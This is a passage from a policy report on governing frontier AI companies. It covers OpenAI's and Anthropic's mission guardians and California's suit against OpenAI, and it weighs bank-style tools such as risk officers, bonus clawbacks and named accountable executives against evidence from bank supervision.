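California's officials soon had to go beyond meetings. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). But at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November he sued the company, accusing it of stonewalling state investigations,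 according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If the accusation is true, it counts against the argument that companies will be open with officials they must deal with for years.

*California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) quotes Bonta as writing that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety". A year earlier, his office had secured a promise that directors would put safety ahead of growth and speed. The defendants include the foundation, whose directors are supposed to guard the mission. No court has yet tested these allegations. The complaint relies on California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which apply to businesses generally, so the state did not need the 2025 agreement to sue.

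The first year offers little evidence that a written duty is enough, although OpenAI might have behaved worse without it. But the attack exposed a problem that no rule about directors' motives could fix, because directors can put safety first only on questions that are brought to them.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's directors may weigh stockholders' returns against safety in every decision. The company relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose directors who will do this well. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explains that the trust should matter most when the company's decisions have consequences far beyond the company.

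Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and elect their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Ben Bernanke, an economist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on banks and financial crises, was appointed a trustee in 2026. Anthropic presented his appointment as a way to help it understand AI's economic effects. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

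Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
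| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's founders keep 50.1 percent of the general vote no matter how many Class A shares the company sells, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can profit from the company through other shares they own, although *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they have committed to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

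The trust's majority on the board is less secure than it appears in the table. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of the seven directors, and the ordinary shareholders' vote, which the founders control, elects another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the company needs the consent of a board committee to appoint or remove that director, and the founders are expected to control that committee.

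If Anthropic's managers wanted to release the model in the example and the trustees wanted another month of testing, the trustees could not order a delay, because under the registration statement they have no authority over daily management and strategy. They could replace their three directors with people who would vote to wait. If the founders' three directors voted to release, the seventh director would decide, and the trust could not remove that person on its own. Replacing the directors might also take more than a month.

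The trustees had a freer choice before the company went public. The anonymous writer loops (2026) reviewed the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* and found that in early October the trust elected four of the seven directors. But one of its seats was vacant and the chief executive could break a tie, so the trust did not have a working majority.

Even if the trust won a dispute, it might lose its power afterwards. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" that would let a supermajority of stockholders fire the trustees, and noted that its full details were not public. loops found no such provision in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

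After reading the registration statement, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees agreed. Their choice might be hard to predict. Many employees own shares that gain value when the company moves fast, but some of the strongest objections to risky releases have come from AI companies' own staff.

Anthropic's founders can outvote public investors. But if a majority of the remaining founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, which could give public investors more influence. Investors also have influence because the company needs money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. It must earn or raise most of the difference, so the founders cannot ignore investors.

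The registration statement reminds investors on its cover of the directors' balancing duty, and names the public benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Mowshowitz titles one section of his reading "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", but he thinks the document plays down how much the company would give up for safety. He reads it as saying that Anthropic would unilaterally accept evaluators inside the company, but would slow development only if the whole industry did. The document also tells investors that Anthropic will fall behind its rivals unless AI takes over improving AI.

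Weeks later, without waiting for an industry agreement, the company postponed training its next model. The founders were evidently willing to do more for safety than Mowshowitz found in the document. A warning to investors also makes a decision like this easier to defend, because people who bought shares after reading it can't easily complain that they expected the company to maximise profit. But the warning does not commit the founders to anything. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

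### Guardians who do too much

Critics of mission guardians usually say they will give in to investors, founders and employees with shares. Fried and Reiter also worry that guardians might take drastic action that costs investors a great deal and defeats the mission, an outcome they call "double trouble". They see this risk because guardians are "agents without principals", meaning that guardians act for others but nobody can replace them for doing it badly. A company also can't easily pay guardians for success, because benefiting humanity has no measure comparable to profit.

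Their first case is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a separate board whose independent directors chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled operations and finance. The two sides settled disagreements privately for about two decades.

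In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Customers boycotted Unilever in protest, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The board's decision hurt investors and also led to the outcome the directors most wanted to prevent, because in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

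Fried and Reiter's second case is OpenAI's 2023 board crisis. The nonprofit's directors tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently in part because they thought the company's safety mission required it. Fried and Reiter say the attempt nearly wiped out OpenAI and its investors. Altman returned, and all but one of the original directors left. The researchers who seemed most concerned with safety eventually left too, some to start potential competitors.

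These cases show that formal control of a board may not be enough to make a decision last. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. A supervisor that ordered a company to remove its chief executive could face the same difficulty.

There is little evidence for a general rule. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians can override investors to serve a mission that sharply conflicts with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two failures among three companies cannot give a reliable failure rate, and the guardians at Ben & Jerry's worked well enough for 20 years before failing. The dispute there concerned a political boycott, which has little in common with a decision about whether a model is safe. Fried discloses that he has acted as an expert witness in private arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers.

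How we assess the OpenAI case also depends on what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. Investors narrowly avoided disaster. The departure of safety researchers weakened OpenAI's own safety work, but it could have helped the wider mission if their new companies were more careful. Fried and Reiter reasonably count the episode as a defeat for the mission as the directors understood it, but that kind of defeat is harder to measure than the grant of a permanent ice cream licence.

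OpenAI's present safety committee can act less drastically than the directors did in 2023. It can ask for another test or delay one model without dismissing anyone. Fried and Reiter believe the risk of double trouble remains at OpenAI because investors still cannot remove the guardians. But these smaller powers should make a ruinous mistake less likely, and they make it easier for guardians to act early.

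Fried and Reiter prefer an override like Anthropic's because it limits what guardians can cost investors. They acknowledge that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little. That is a serious weakness if safety is the main concern. Trustees who expect investors or founders to remove them will order only delays those people can tolerate. A 30-day delay that cost $0.6 billion might survive, but permanently shelving the company's best model probably would not, even if the danger justified it.

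A supervisor could help with both problems without giving investors an override. Guardians who had to explain their decisions to a public official would no longer answer only to themselves. The official could ask why they had approved a risky release, or question a drastic step before they took it. California has an early form of this relationship with OpenAI's foundation, but the state lacks the technical access to judge the foundation's answers.

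### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon in early 2026 supports the view that a company's leaders can matter more than its legal form. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the government and military contractors.

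Anthropic did not need an unusual structure to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits in public, and the trust has no authority over contracts of this kind. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company could also have refused, on the grounds that giving way would harm the company's reputation. Under Anthropic's structure, different leaders could have accepted the terms and argued that helping the country's armed forces benefited humanity.

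Legal form may still have helped. Directors of a public benefit corporation can refuse a contract on principle without claiming that refusing will be profitable. But founders who care about safety are more likely to choose such a form, so it is hard to separate the structure's effect from that of the people who designed it, and one dispute is not enough to do so. The structure could matter much more if leaders change their minds or leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

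The dispute also complicates the case for giving officials more power over AI companies. The government used its power as a customer to push against Anthropic's limits on how people could use its models. A supervisor who answered to the same president might come under pressure to take the government's side.

### Companies without guardians

Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have no mission guardians comparable to those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the White House accord, they have promised only to try to convene independent directors to check compliance. Like Anthropic's founders, Meta's founder controls most of his company's votes. This control can protect him from impatient investors, but nobody inside Meta has a separate power to put safety first.

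Fried and Reiter warn that guardians at one or two companies will do society little good, because rivals without them will take the profitable opportunities that the guarded companies give up. This fits Gan's finding about a single developer that slows down. If OpenAI's committee held back a model for a month, some of the customers and some of the risk could move to Google.

California could bargain with OpenAI because OpenAI had started as a charity and wanted to restructure. The state has no similar leverage over Google, Meta or SpaceX. Fried and Reiter also expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors cannot remove, so a government that wanted all AI companies to have a mission-only duty would have to impose it by law.

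## Which governance tools could a supervisor require and check?

A law could require every frontier developer, including Google, Meta and SpaceX, to make smaller changes than adopting a mission-only duty. Bank regulators have experience with most of the candidate tools, such as chief risk officers who report to the board, bonuses that a company can take back, and executives who are personally accountable for particular risks. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would extend several of these tools to AI.

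Most of the governance tools change what directors know. Pay rules and personal responsibility also change what individual managers stand to gain or lose. None of the tools changes the company's calculation in the release example, where shipping early brings in $0.6 billion against an expected loss of $0.5 billion. But they all leave records that a supervisor can read, and good records make a 60-day hold more likely when managers have skipped a test. The example developer would finish its tests voluntarily if it saw more than about a 14 percent chance of such a hold.

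### The directors' duty to monitor

Under Delaware law, directors already have a duty to monitor their company's main risks. Under the Caremark standard, named after a 1996 case, they breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting those risks to the board, or if they have a system and knowingly ignore its reports. A company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

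Jack Marchand, a shareholder of the American ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries, relied on this duty after contaminated ice cream killed three people. The company had to recall all its products and lay off over a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Managers had received ten reports of listeria, the bacterium responsible, in the year before the outbreak. VanHofwegen notes in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that Marchand found no mention of these reports in that year's board minutes.

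A lower court dismissed his suit, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously let it go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The court held that the facts he alleged supported an inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the directors could not rely on the company's nominal compliance with food regulations, because it did not show what the board itself was monitoring. Managers briefed the board on operations, but they chose whether to mention food safety. According to JD Supra, the court considered this inadequate for a risk that was "essential and mission critical".

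Model safety would probably count as such a risk at Anthropic or OpenAI, which sell little besides AI. Lawyers for Google or Meta could argue that one model's faults affect only a small part of a large business. At any of these companies, though, the duty mainly requires the board to be informed. A board that received the safety team's report, discussed it and voted to release the model would probably have met the standard. Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Fiduciary Duty Claims in Derivative Lawsuit* describes the bar for these suits as high, and the ruling in Marchand's favour decided only that his case could continue.

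Such suits protect the public only if the fear of being sued makes directors watch for dangers to the public as well as to the company. Shareholders bring them on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. The families of the people who died would have received nothing from Marchand's claim. Directors could also personally repay only a tiny fraction of the harm from a disaster.

Model legislation in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes they cause, meaning they would be liable without proof of fault.

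A supervisor could use the duty to monitor before anyone is hurt, whereas Marchand could examine the company's records only after the deaths. The supervisor could agree with a developer in advance on the safety information that managers must pass to the board, and then check the minutes. This information would have to include warnings that nobody yet understands, such as the unauthorised traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed two months before they grasped its significance. If the supervisor then sent the board a written finding, directors who ignored it would also be easier to sue.

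### An independent safety committee

Regulators often want a smaller group of directors to follow one kind of risk, because a full board has many other things to discuss. Under the White House accord, a committee of independent directors would hear from the teams that run a company's safety controls and from its internal and external auditors, and would make sure the company fixed the problems they found (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

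The committee's members would not receive a bonus for a launch, so they would have less reason than managers to believe the lowest plausible estimate of the risk. But at an ordinary company they would still owe duties to shareholders. They would also need the authority to delay a launch, as OpenAI's safety committee has, because otherwise they could only advise.

Formally independent directors can still be reluctant to challenge the people they oversee. In the Blue Bell case, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted that one director could judge the company's leaders impartially, because he had close business and personal ties to the family that ran it.

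Many bank risk committees have lacked financial expertise. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 large US banking groups between 1995 and 2010. In about 69 percent of the yearly observations, no independent director on the committee responsible for risk had any experience in finance. An AI company could similarly fill its committee with distinguished people who lack the expertise to judge the quality of safety tests.

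The bank committees met 5.4 times a year on average, or about every 68 days. At that pace, more than half of 30-day release decisions would begin and end between meetings. A supervisor should therefore ask who can call a special meeting, and compare the dates of the committee's papers with launch dates. It should also ask whether members can question the safety team without managers in the room.

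Counting the launches a committee has stopped would be less informative, because managers may drop a risky plan when they expect the committee to reject it. That effect would not appear in the committee's votes.

### A safety chief whom the chief executive cannot dismiss

In the release example, the head of safety asked for another month of testing and the chief executive refused. If she also reported to the board, she could raise her objection there before the launch. She would risk less by going to the board if the chief executive needed its consent to dismiss her or cut her pay.

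Banks have a comparable post, the chief risk officer, and Ellul and Yerramilli provide the best evidence on whether it matters. They scored each bank's risk management every year on six measures:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
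- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

The researchers combined the six into one index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighting that best captures how they vary together. They then compared the index with each bank's tail risk, defined as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. The average bank's tail risk was 4.7 percent.

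Banks with stronger risk management had lower tail risk the following year. In a comparison across banks, a score one standard deviation higher on the risk management index, a typical difference between banks, went with 5.4 percent lower tail risk. In a comparison of each bank with itself over time, the reduction was 13.2 percent, which would lower the average fall on bad days from 4.7 to about 4.1 percent. Banks that scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the 2007-2008 financial crisis.

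The study does not prove that the risk officers caused the difference, because a bank that becomes more cautious may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that growing caution could not explain the whole result. But they found that the banks hit hardest by the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their controls more than other banks afterwards. If a reckless company's habits are that persistent, a supervisor who forces it to appoint a risk officer may get less benefit than the study's average suggests.

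The main rival hypothesis was that banks appoint risk officers "merely to satisfy bank supervisors" while traders and executives keep the real power. The results count against this as a general description, but having a chief risk officer proved little. Only 40 percent of the banks had one in 1994, and all of them did by 2008, in the middle of the crisis. Even in 2009, fewer than half had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives. A supervisor should therefore look at the officer's rank, pay and staff. The index did not cover who could dismiss the officer, so the case for protection from dismissal rests more on reasoning than on this evidence.

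Tail risk is also a measure of losses to shareholders. A risk officer who protects a bank from ruin does something its owners should want, although the study found that investors rewarded strong controls only during the crisis. The head of safety at an AI company would need a mandate beyond protecting the company. Otherwise, she would compare the same $0.6 billion and $0.5 billion as everyone else and approve the launch.

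By late 2025, few AI companies had committed to having a dedicated executive risk officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score for having such an officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 percent each. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may have had an officer their frameworks did not mention.

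ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the full version of the advocacy group's blueprint, would require every covered developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. A company could meet that requirement by choosing someone junior. To prevent this, a supervisor could require the company to report the officer's departure within days, and could interview that person without the company present. It could also read the officer's written objections and check how managers responded. The supervisor would have reason to look more closely at an officer who approved every launch without conditions.

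### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company follows its own policies. In banks and other large companies, they usually report to a committee of the board so that the managers they check do not control their work. The White House accord calls for a similar internal team to confirm that safety controls are working and that the company has fixed known problems.

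In the release example, an internal auditor would notice that the company hadn't finished the tests its own procedure required. Managers could still launch, but they would have to override a written rule. The board and the supervisor would both find out, so managers would find it harder to explain the unfinished tests as an oversight.

Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 developers a score of zero for internal audit. They argue that such mechanisms help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other high-risk industries. This argument from experience is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a measured effect on accidents or losses.

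An auditor can only hold a company to the rules the company has written. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and an auditor cannot show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. A company that lowers its standard before a launch can pass an honest audit.

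ARI deals with this by separating the question of whether a developer follows its own framework from the question of whether that framework is good enough. Auditors outside government could eventually help to answer the first, but ARI would always leave the second to the government. Under its plan, federal minimum standards could rise but never fall below the level of safety already set.

A supervisor could check a company's audit team fairly easily by reading its annual plan. If the plan covered expense claims and data privacy but left out release decisions, the team would not be auditing safety. The supervisor could also check how long findings had gone unresolved, since managers can accept every criticism without acting on any of them. Officials could also repeat a few audits to see whether they reached the same conclusions.

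### Pay that managers can lose

The product group's bonus plan in the release example rewards a launch before the end of the quarter. After the 2008 crisis, British regulators decided that bonuses of this kind had encouraged bankers to take risks whose costs appeared years later. They made large banks defer part of each senior employee's bonus and pay part of it in shares. A bank had to be able to cancel the unpaid part if it discovered losses or misconduct, and to reclaim bonuses it had already paid. From 2014 a cap also limited bonuses to 100 percent of fixed pay, or 200 percent if shareholders agreed.

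There is some evidence that the rules reduced risk. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) describes a study that compared UK banks with other companies and with banks abroad. The banks under the new rules became less exposed to risk across the financial system and contributed less to it. The paper also describes a laboratory experiment in which both a bonus cap and the threat of cancelled bonuses discouraged excessive risk-taking. The cap was less effective when pay depended on doing better than others, which is close to the position of managers racing a rival to market.

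Banks also found ways to soften the rules. Sakalauskaite and Harris examined pay at six major UK banks from 2014 to 2019. When an employee's bonus came close to the 200 percent limit, fixed pay grew about 5 percent more the next year than it did for similar colleagues, and total pay did not grow detectably more slowly. After regulators lengthened the deferral period for some senior staff in 2016, their total pay rose more than their colleagues' did. Their banks also nearly halved the share of bonuses deferred beyond the legal minimum. Promotions and other new rules may explain part of the rise in pay.

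Britain abolished its cap on bankers' bonuses in October 2023, while the European Union kept its own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) reports that UK banks' tail risk did not rise significantly compared with that of EU banks, though UK banks borrowed more and their shares moved more closely with the market. Total pay for their top managers rose by about 17 percent. Limits on bonus size therefore look less useful than rules about when a company pays bonuses and what can cancel them.

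The usual rule, which cancels bonuses after harm occurs, would do almost nothing to prevent rare disasters. Suppose the head of product receives $1 million for launching on time and would have to return it after a disaster. If skipping the tests raises the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost to her is $1,000. If the company instead cancelled the bonus whenever a model shipped with required tests unfinished, she would lose the whole $1 million by skipping them. A supervisor should therefore want pay to depend on safety work it can observe, such as completed tests and repaired faults, and not only on harm.

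Paying executives in shares would not help either. The early release is worth $100 million to shareholders on average, so an executive who owns 1 percent of the company gains $1 million from it. Requiring her to hold the shares for ten years would give her a reason to care about the company's distant losses, but not about harm to strangers that the company never pays for. Founders also have large shareholdings that rules about bonuses would not affect.

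According to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025), British regulators have loosened the deferral rules by cutting the maximum wait for a full bonus from eight years to four. When banks set a senior manager's bonus, the regulators also want them to consider how well that person has dealt with the supervisor's priorities. An AI company could usefully apply this idea by holding back a launch bonus until the supervisor had closed its findings about the model.

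Pay is one of the easier subjects to inspect because contracts and payroll records document it. But a supervisor would have to look at total pay over several years, because a company can replace a lost bonus with a higher salary or a new grant of shares. It should also look for safety targets that every executive meets every year, because a bonus they always receive in full is effectively part of their salary.

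### Named executives with personal responsibility

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The government responded in 2016 with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which requires the most senior people at a bank to have a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. Managers must take reasonable steps to control their areas, and if something goes wrong, the regulator has the burden of proving that they did not.

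In the release example, one named executive would be responsible for the decision to launch. That executive could not later say that the safety team, the product group and the board shared the responsibility. Before approving the launch, he or she would probably want to see the test results and a written explanation of why skipping the remaining tests was acceptable. This could lead to a more careful decision, or it could only add paperwork.

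The main official review is the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. In the PRA's survey, 94 percent of senior managers and 96 percent of firms thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70 percent of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

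The PRA itself advised caution about a survey that a regulator had sent to the firms it regulates. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that fewer than a tenth of the institutions covered had responded. A separate survey of bank employees is a little more convincing because it asked more junior staff. The share who agreed that their leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers and concluded that banks had become more cautious about risk, but Mondaq reports that it found less evidence of change among other staff.

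None of these surveys identifies a bank decision that the new regime changed. The PRA also found nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led firms to cut a responsible person's bonus, but it could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent.

Penalties have been rare. Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking its conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, who held some 7,850 posts. *Rumblings over UK review of ‘bad apples’ regime* reports that in the regime's first six years only one person, Jes Staley, faced enforcement action under it. Staley, then the head of Barclays, had mishandled a whistleblower's complaint.

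In 2018, a failed computer upgrade at the British bank TSB left many of its 5.2 million customers unable to use their accounts. Regulators later fined the bank's former information chief £81,620, according to The Independent's *Bank of England fines former TSB executive over 2018 IT meltdown*. The calculation started from 15 percent of his relevant income, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. For an AI executive with an income of $5 million, 15 percent would be $750,000, less than the $1 million that a 1 percent shareholder gains from the early release. The executive would probably worry less about the fine than about losing the regulator's approval, and with it the chance of another senior job in the industry.

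Britain is now making the regime lighter. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets a target of halving the burden on firms. The government plans to let firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval, and to remove from statute the rule that they certify thousands of less senior staff every year. Several firms had told the government that the certificate was now a formality, as happens when a regulator requires a document but seldom checks what supports it. The most senior managers will remain personally responsible.

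An AI supervisor that copied the regime would need shorter deadlines. British firms now have up to six months to report changes in who is responsible for what, according to Chambers (2026). OpenAI closed four safety teams in roughly two years, so a six-month-old list might name people whose jobs no longer existed. The supervisor would also have to make sure that the named person really made the decisions. A company could name a vice-president while its founder still chose the launch dates. The easiest way to find out would be to ask the vice-president's staff who chose the last launch date.

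### Protected channels for staff who object

Committees and risk chiefs can act only on problems they know about, and employees often learn of them first. ARI's blueprint would legally protect people who disclose violations, and a disclosure could prompt a special examination of the company. If examiners found evidence of imminent and severe harm, senior officials could order an immediate halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A warning from one engineer could therefore stop a launch within days. In the release example, this process would raise the chance of a hold more than any annual audit would, because the head of safety and her whole team know the tests are unfinished.

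Legal protection may not be enough to get employees to speak up. Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, argues that companies can offset this protection with generous departure packages and non-disclosure agreements. She quotes an open letter in which AI workers complained that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". Employees with unsold shares also lose money if their warning delays the company's growth.

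Ferreras would go much further and give workers their own elected chamber alongside the board. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and the workers could veto major strategic decisions. This would give safety researchers power without requiring anyone to risk a career. But most workers would not be safety researchers, and workers who own shares might be as impatient to launch as the investors they are meant to balance.

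Most of the evidence for whistleblower channels comes from cases where they failed. At Blue Bell, managers received ten warnings and apparently did not pass them on. At Barclays, the chief executive mishandled a complaint. These cases show why a channel should bypass managers, but they don't show how many accidents a good channel prevents.

A whistleblowing hotline is easy to set up but hard to assess, because if nobody has used it, the company may be safe or its staff may be afraid. A supervisor would learn more by reading the company's departure agreements and checking what happened to the pay and jobs of people who had complained. It could also interview a random sample of engineers and compare their worries with the reports that reached the board. British banks must make one senior manager responsible for how well their whistleblowing arrangements work, so a supervisor knows whom to ask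 when staff concerns differ from what the board was told.

### Published safety spending

Publishing a safety budget is the mildest of these tools because it doesn't force anyone to spend more. It relies on embarrassment, since customers, employees and investors could compare developers, and a company that spent far less than its rivals would have to explain why. The comparison could also lead a company that was spending more than its rivals to decide it could safely cut back.

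Regular figures on safety spending would be more useful to a supervisor than a single total. The research on workplace injuries suggested that companies trying to meet a profit forecast cut spending they can postpone. If a developer's safety spending fell just before it reported its earnings, officials could ask what work had stopped. ARI wants developers to report to the government every quarter on how far AI has taken over their research, and to report major changes within four business days. The same reports could include the staff and computing power assigned to safety.

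Companies could easily inflate the numbers by counting work they would have done anyway, as they could under California's proposed spending minimum. Officials would need a common definition of what counts, and access to computing logs and project lists to check that companies followed it. Even an accurate figure would not show whether the spending had any effect. In the release example, the company had paid for a safety team that asked for the right test, but the chief executive overruled the team.

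### Ranking the tools

The table ranks the tools by the strength of the evidence that they change behaviour. Where two are about equal, the one that is easier to check comes first.

| Tool | Evidence | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Safety chief with rank and access to the board | Moderate: lower tail risk at US banks, cause uncertain | Medium: rank and pay are visible, influence is not |
| Pay that managers can lose | Mixed: less risk in some studies, offsetting pay rises in others | Medium: contracts are clear, replacement pay takes longer to find |
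| Named executives | Limited: mostly surveys, few penalties | Easy, except for who really decides |
| Independent safety committee | Limited: two of the six measures in the bank index | Medium: minutes show discussion, not its effect |
| Internal audit | Weak: experience in other industries | Medium: officials can repeat an audit |
| Protected channels for staff | Weak: individual cases, mostly failures | Hard: silence is ambiguous |
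| Published safety spending | Very weak: indirect | Hard without a common definition |

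## What does the record of bank supervision show?

Bank supervisors have spent decades trying to restrain companies whose owners gain from risk. Economists have compared banks that had more supervision with banks that had less, which nobody can yet do for AI developers.

### Who gains when a bank takes risks

Banks invest mostly borrowed money. *Bank Governance* (Becht, Bolton and Roell, 2026) puts banks' typical leverage at about ten to one, far above that of most other companies. Shareholders keep the profits if a bank's investments do well, but can lose only what they put in.

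Becht and colleagues illustrate the result with a bank that has $30 of assets and owes creditors $30, so its shares would be worth nothing if it closed today. The bank can spend $10 on a project that has a 10 percent chance of returning $80 and otherwise returns nothing.

| Outcome | Chance | Assets afterwards | Shareholders receive | Creditors receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rejects the project | – | $30 | $0 | $30 |
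| Project succeeds | 10 percent | $100 | $70 | $30 |
| Project fails | 90 percent | $20 | $0 | $20 |

On average, the project gives shareholders $7 and costs creditors $9. The net loss is $2, but managers who act for the shareholders will go ahead with it. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and the temptation grows as a bank approaches insolvency.

In most industries, lenders would notice that a company was taking dangerous risks and refuse to lend to it. Insured depositors have no reason to check a bank's risks, because the government will repay them, so supervisors have to check instead. A big bank's other creditors may not check either, if they expect a rescue. When a bank fails, the losses fall on the deposit insurer, taxpayers and the wider economy. Between 2007 and 2010, 325 bank failures cost the US deposit insurance fund $79.3 billion.

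A frontier developer's shareholders are in a similar position, because they too can lose no more than their shares are worth. Banks and AI developers can also increase their risks quickly, a bank by trading or lending and a developer by releasing a model, while a manufacturer usually has to build a factory first.

### Shareholder-friendly boards

If shareholders gain from risk, a bank whose board serves them faithfully should take more risk. Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, compared the share returns of large banks around the world from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards, which most observers would have called better governed, generally did worse. So did the banks whose shares had performed best in 2006. Investors had apparently rewarded those banks for taking risks that later caused heavy losses.

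The study measured losses to shareholders, so it cannot show how much harm the banks did to anyone else. It may also have missed some important failures. In a discussion of an early draft, Gorton noted that its minimum deposit level excluded Northern Rock, a British bank that suffered a run in 2007.

Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Governance and Bank Insolvency Risk*, looked more directly at the danger of failure. They scored banks in 22 countries on 44 features that give shareholders more power, such as having few barriers to a takeover. They then compared these scores with each bank's Z-score from 2004 to 2008:

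Z = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

Banks that gave shareholders more power were closer to failure, as measured by the Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which a bank's return would have to fall to make it insolvent. They also had more bad loans and less solid capital. When the economy was growing fast, they reported fewer bad loans, which Anginer and colleagues suspect was a way to preserve capital and keep lending.

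The link between shareholder power and risk was stronger at large banks and in countries whose governments could afford to rescue banks. In *Corporate governance of banks and financial stability* (2018), the same team found that shareholder-friendly banks also posed more risk to the whole banking system. They confirmed their findings by comparing banks with other companies and studying a change in governance rules that the banks had not chosen.

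Giving investors more power over a frontier developer could therefore make it less safe. But the effect might be weaker than in banking, where it comes partly from government guarantees, because AI developers have no equivalent of deposit insurance.

Beltratti and Stulz also found no systematic evidence that stronger regulation had helped banks through the crisis. Banks in countries with tighter limits on their activities did better, but they had not been less risky beforehand. These comparisons are based on regulators' formal powers, and regulators with the same powers may use them very differently.

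### Savings banks that lost their supervisors

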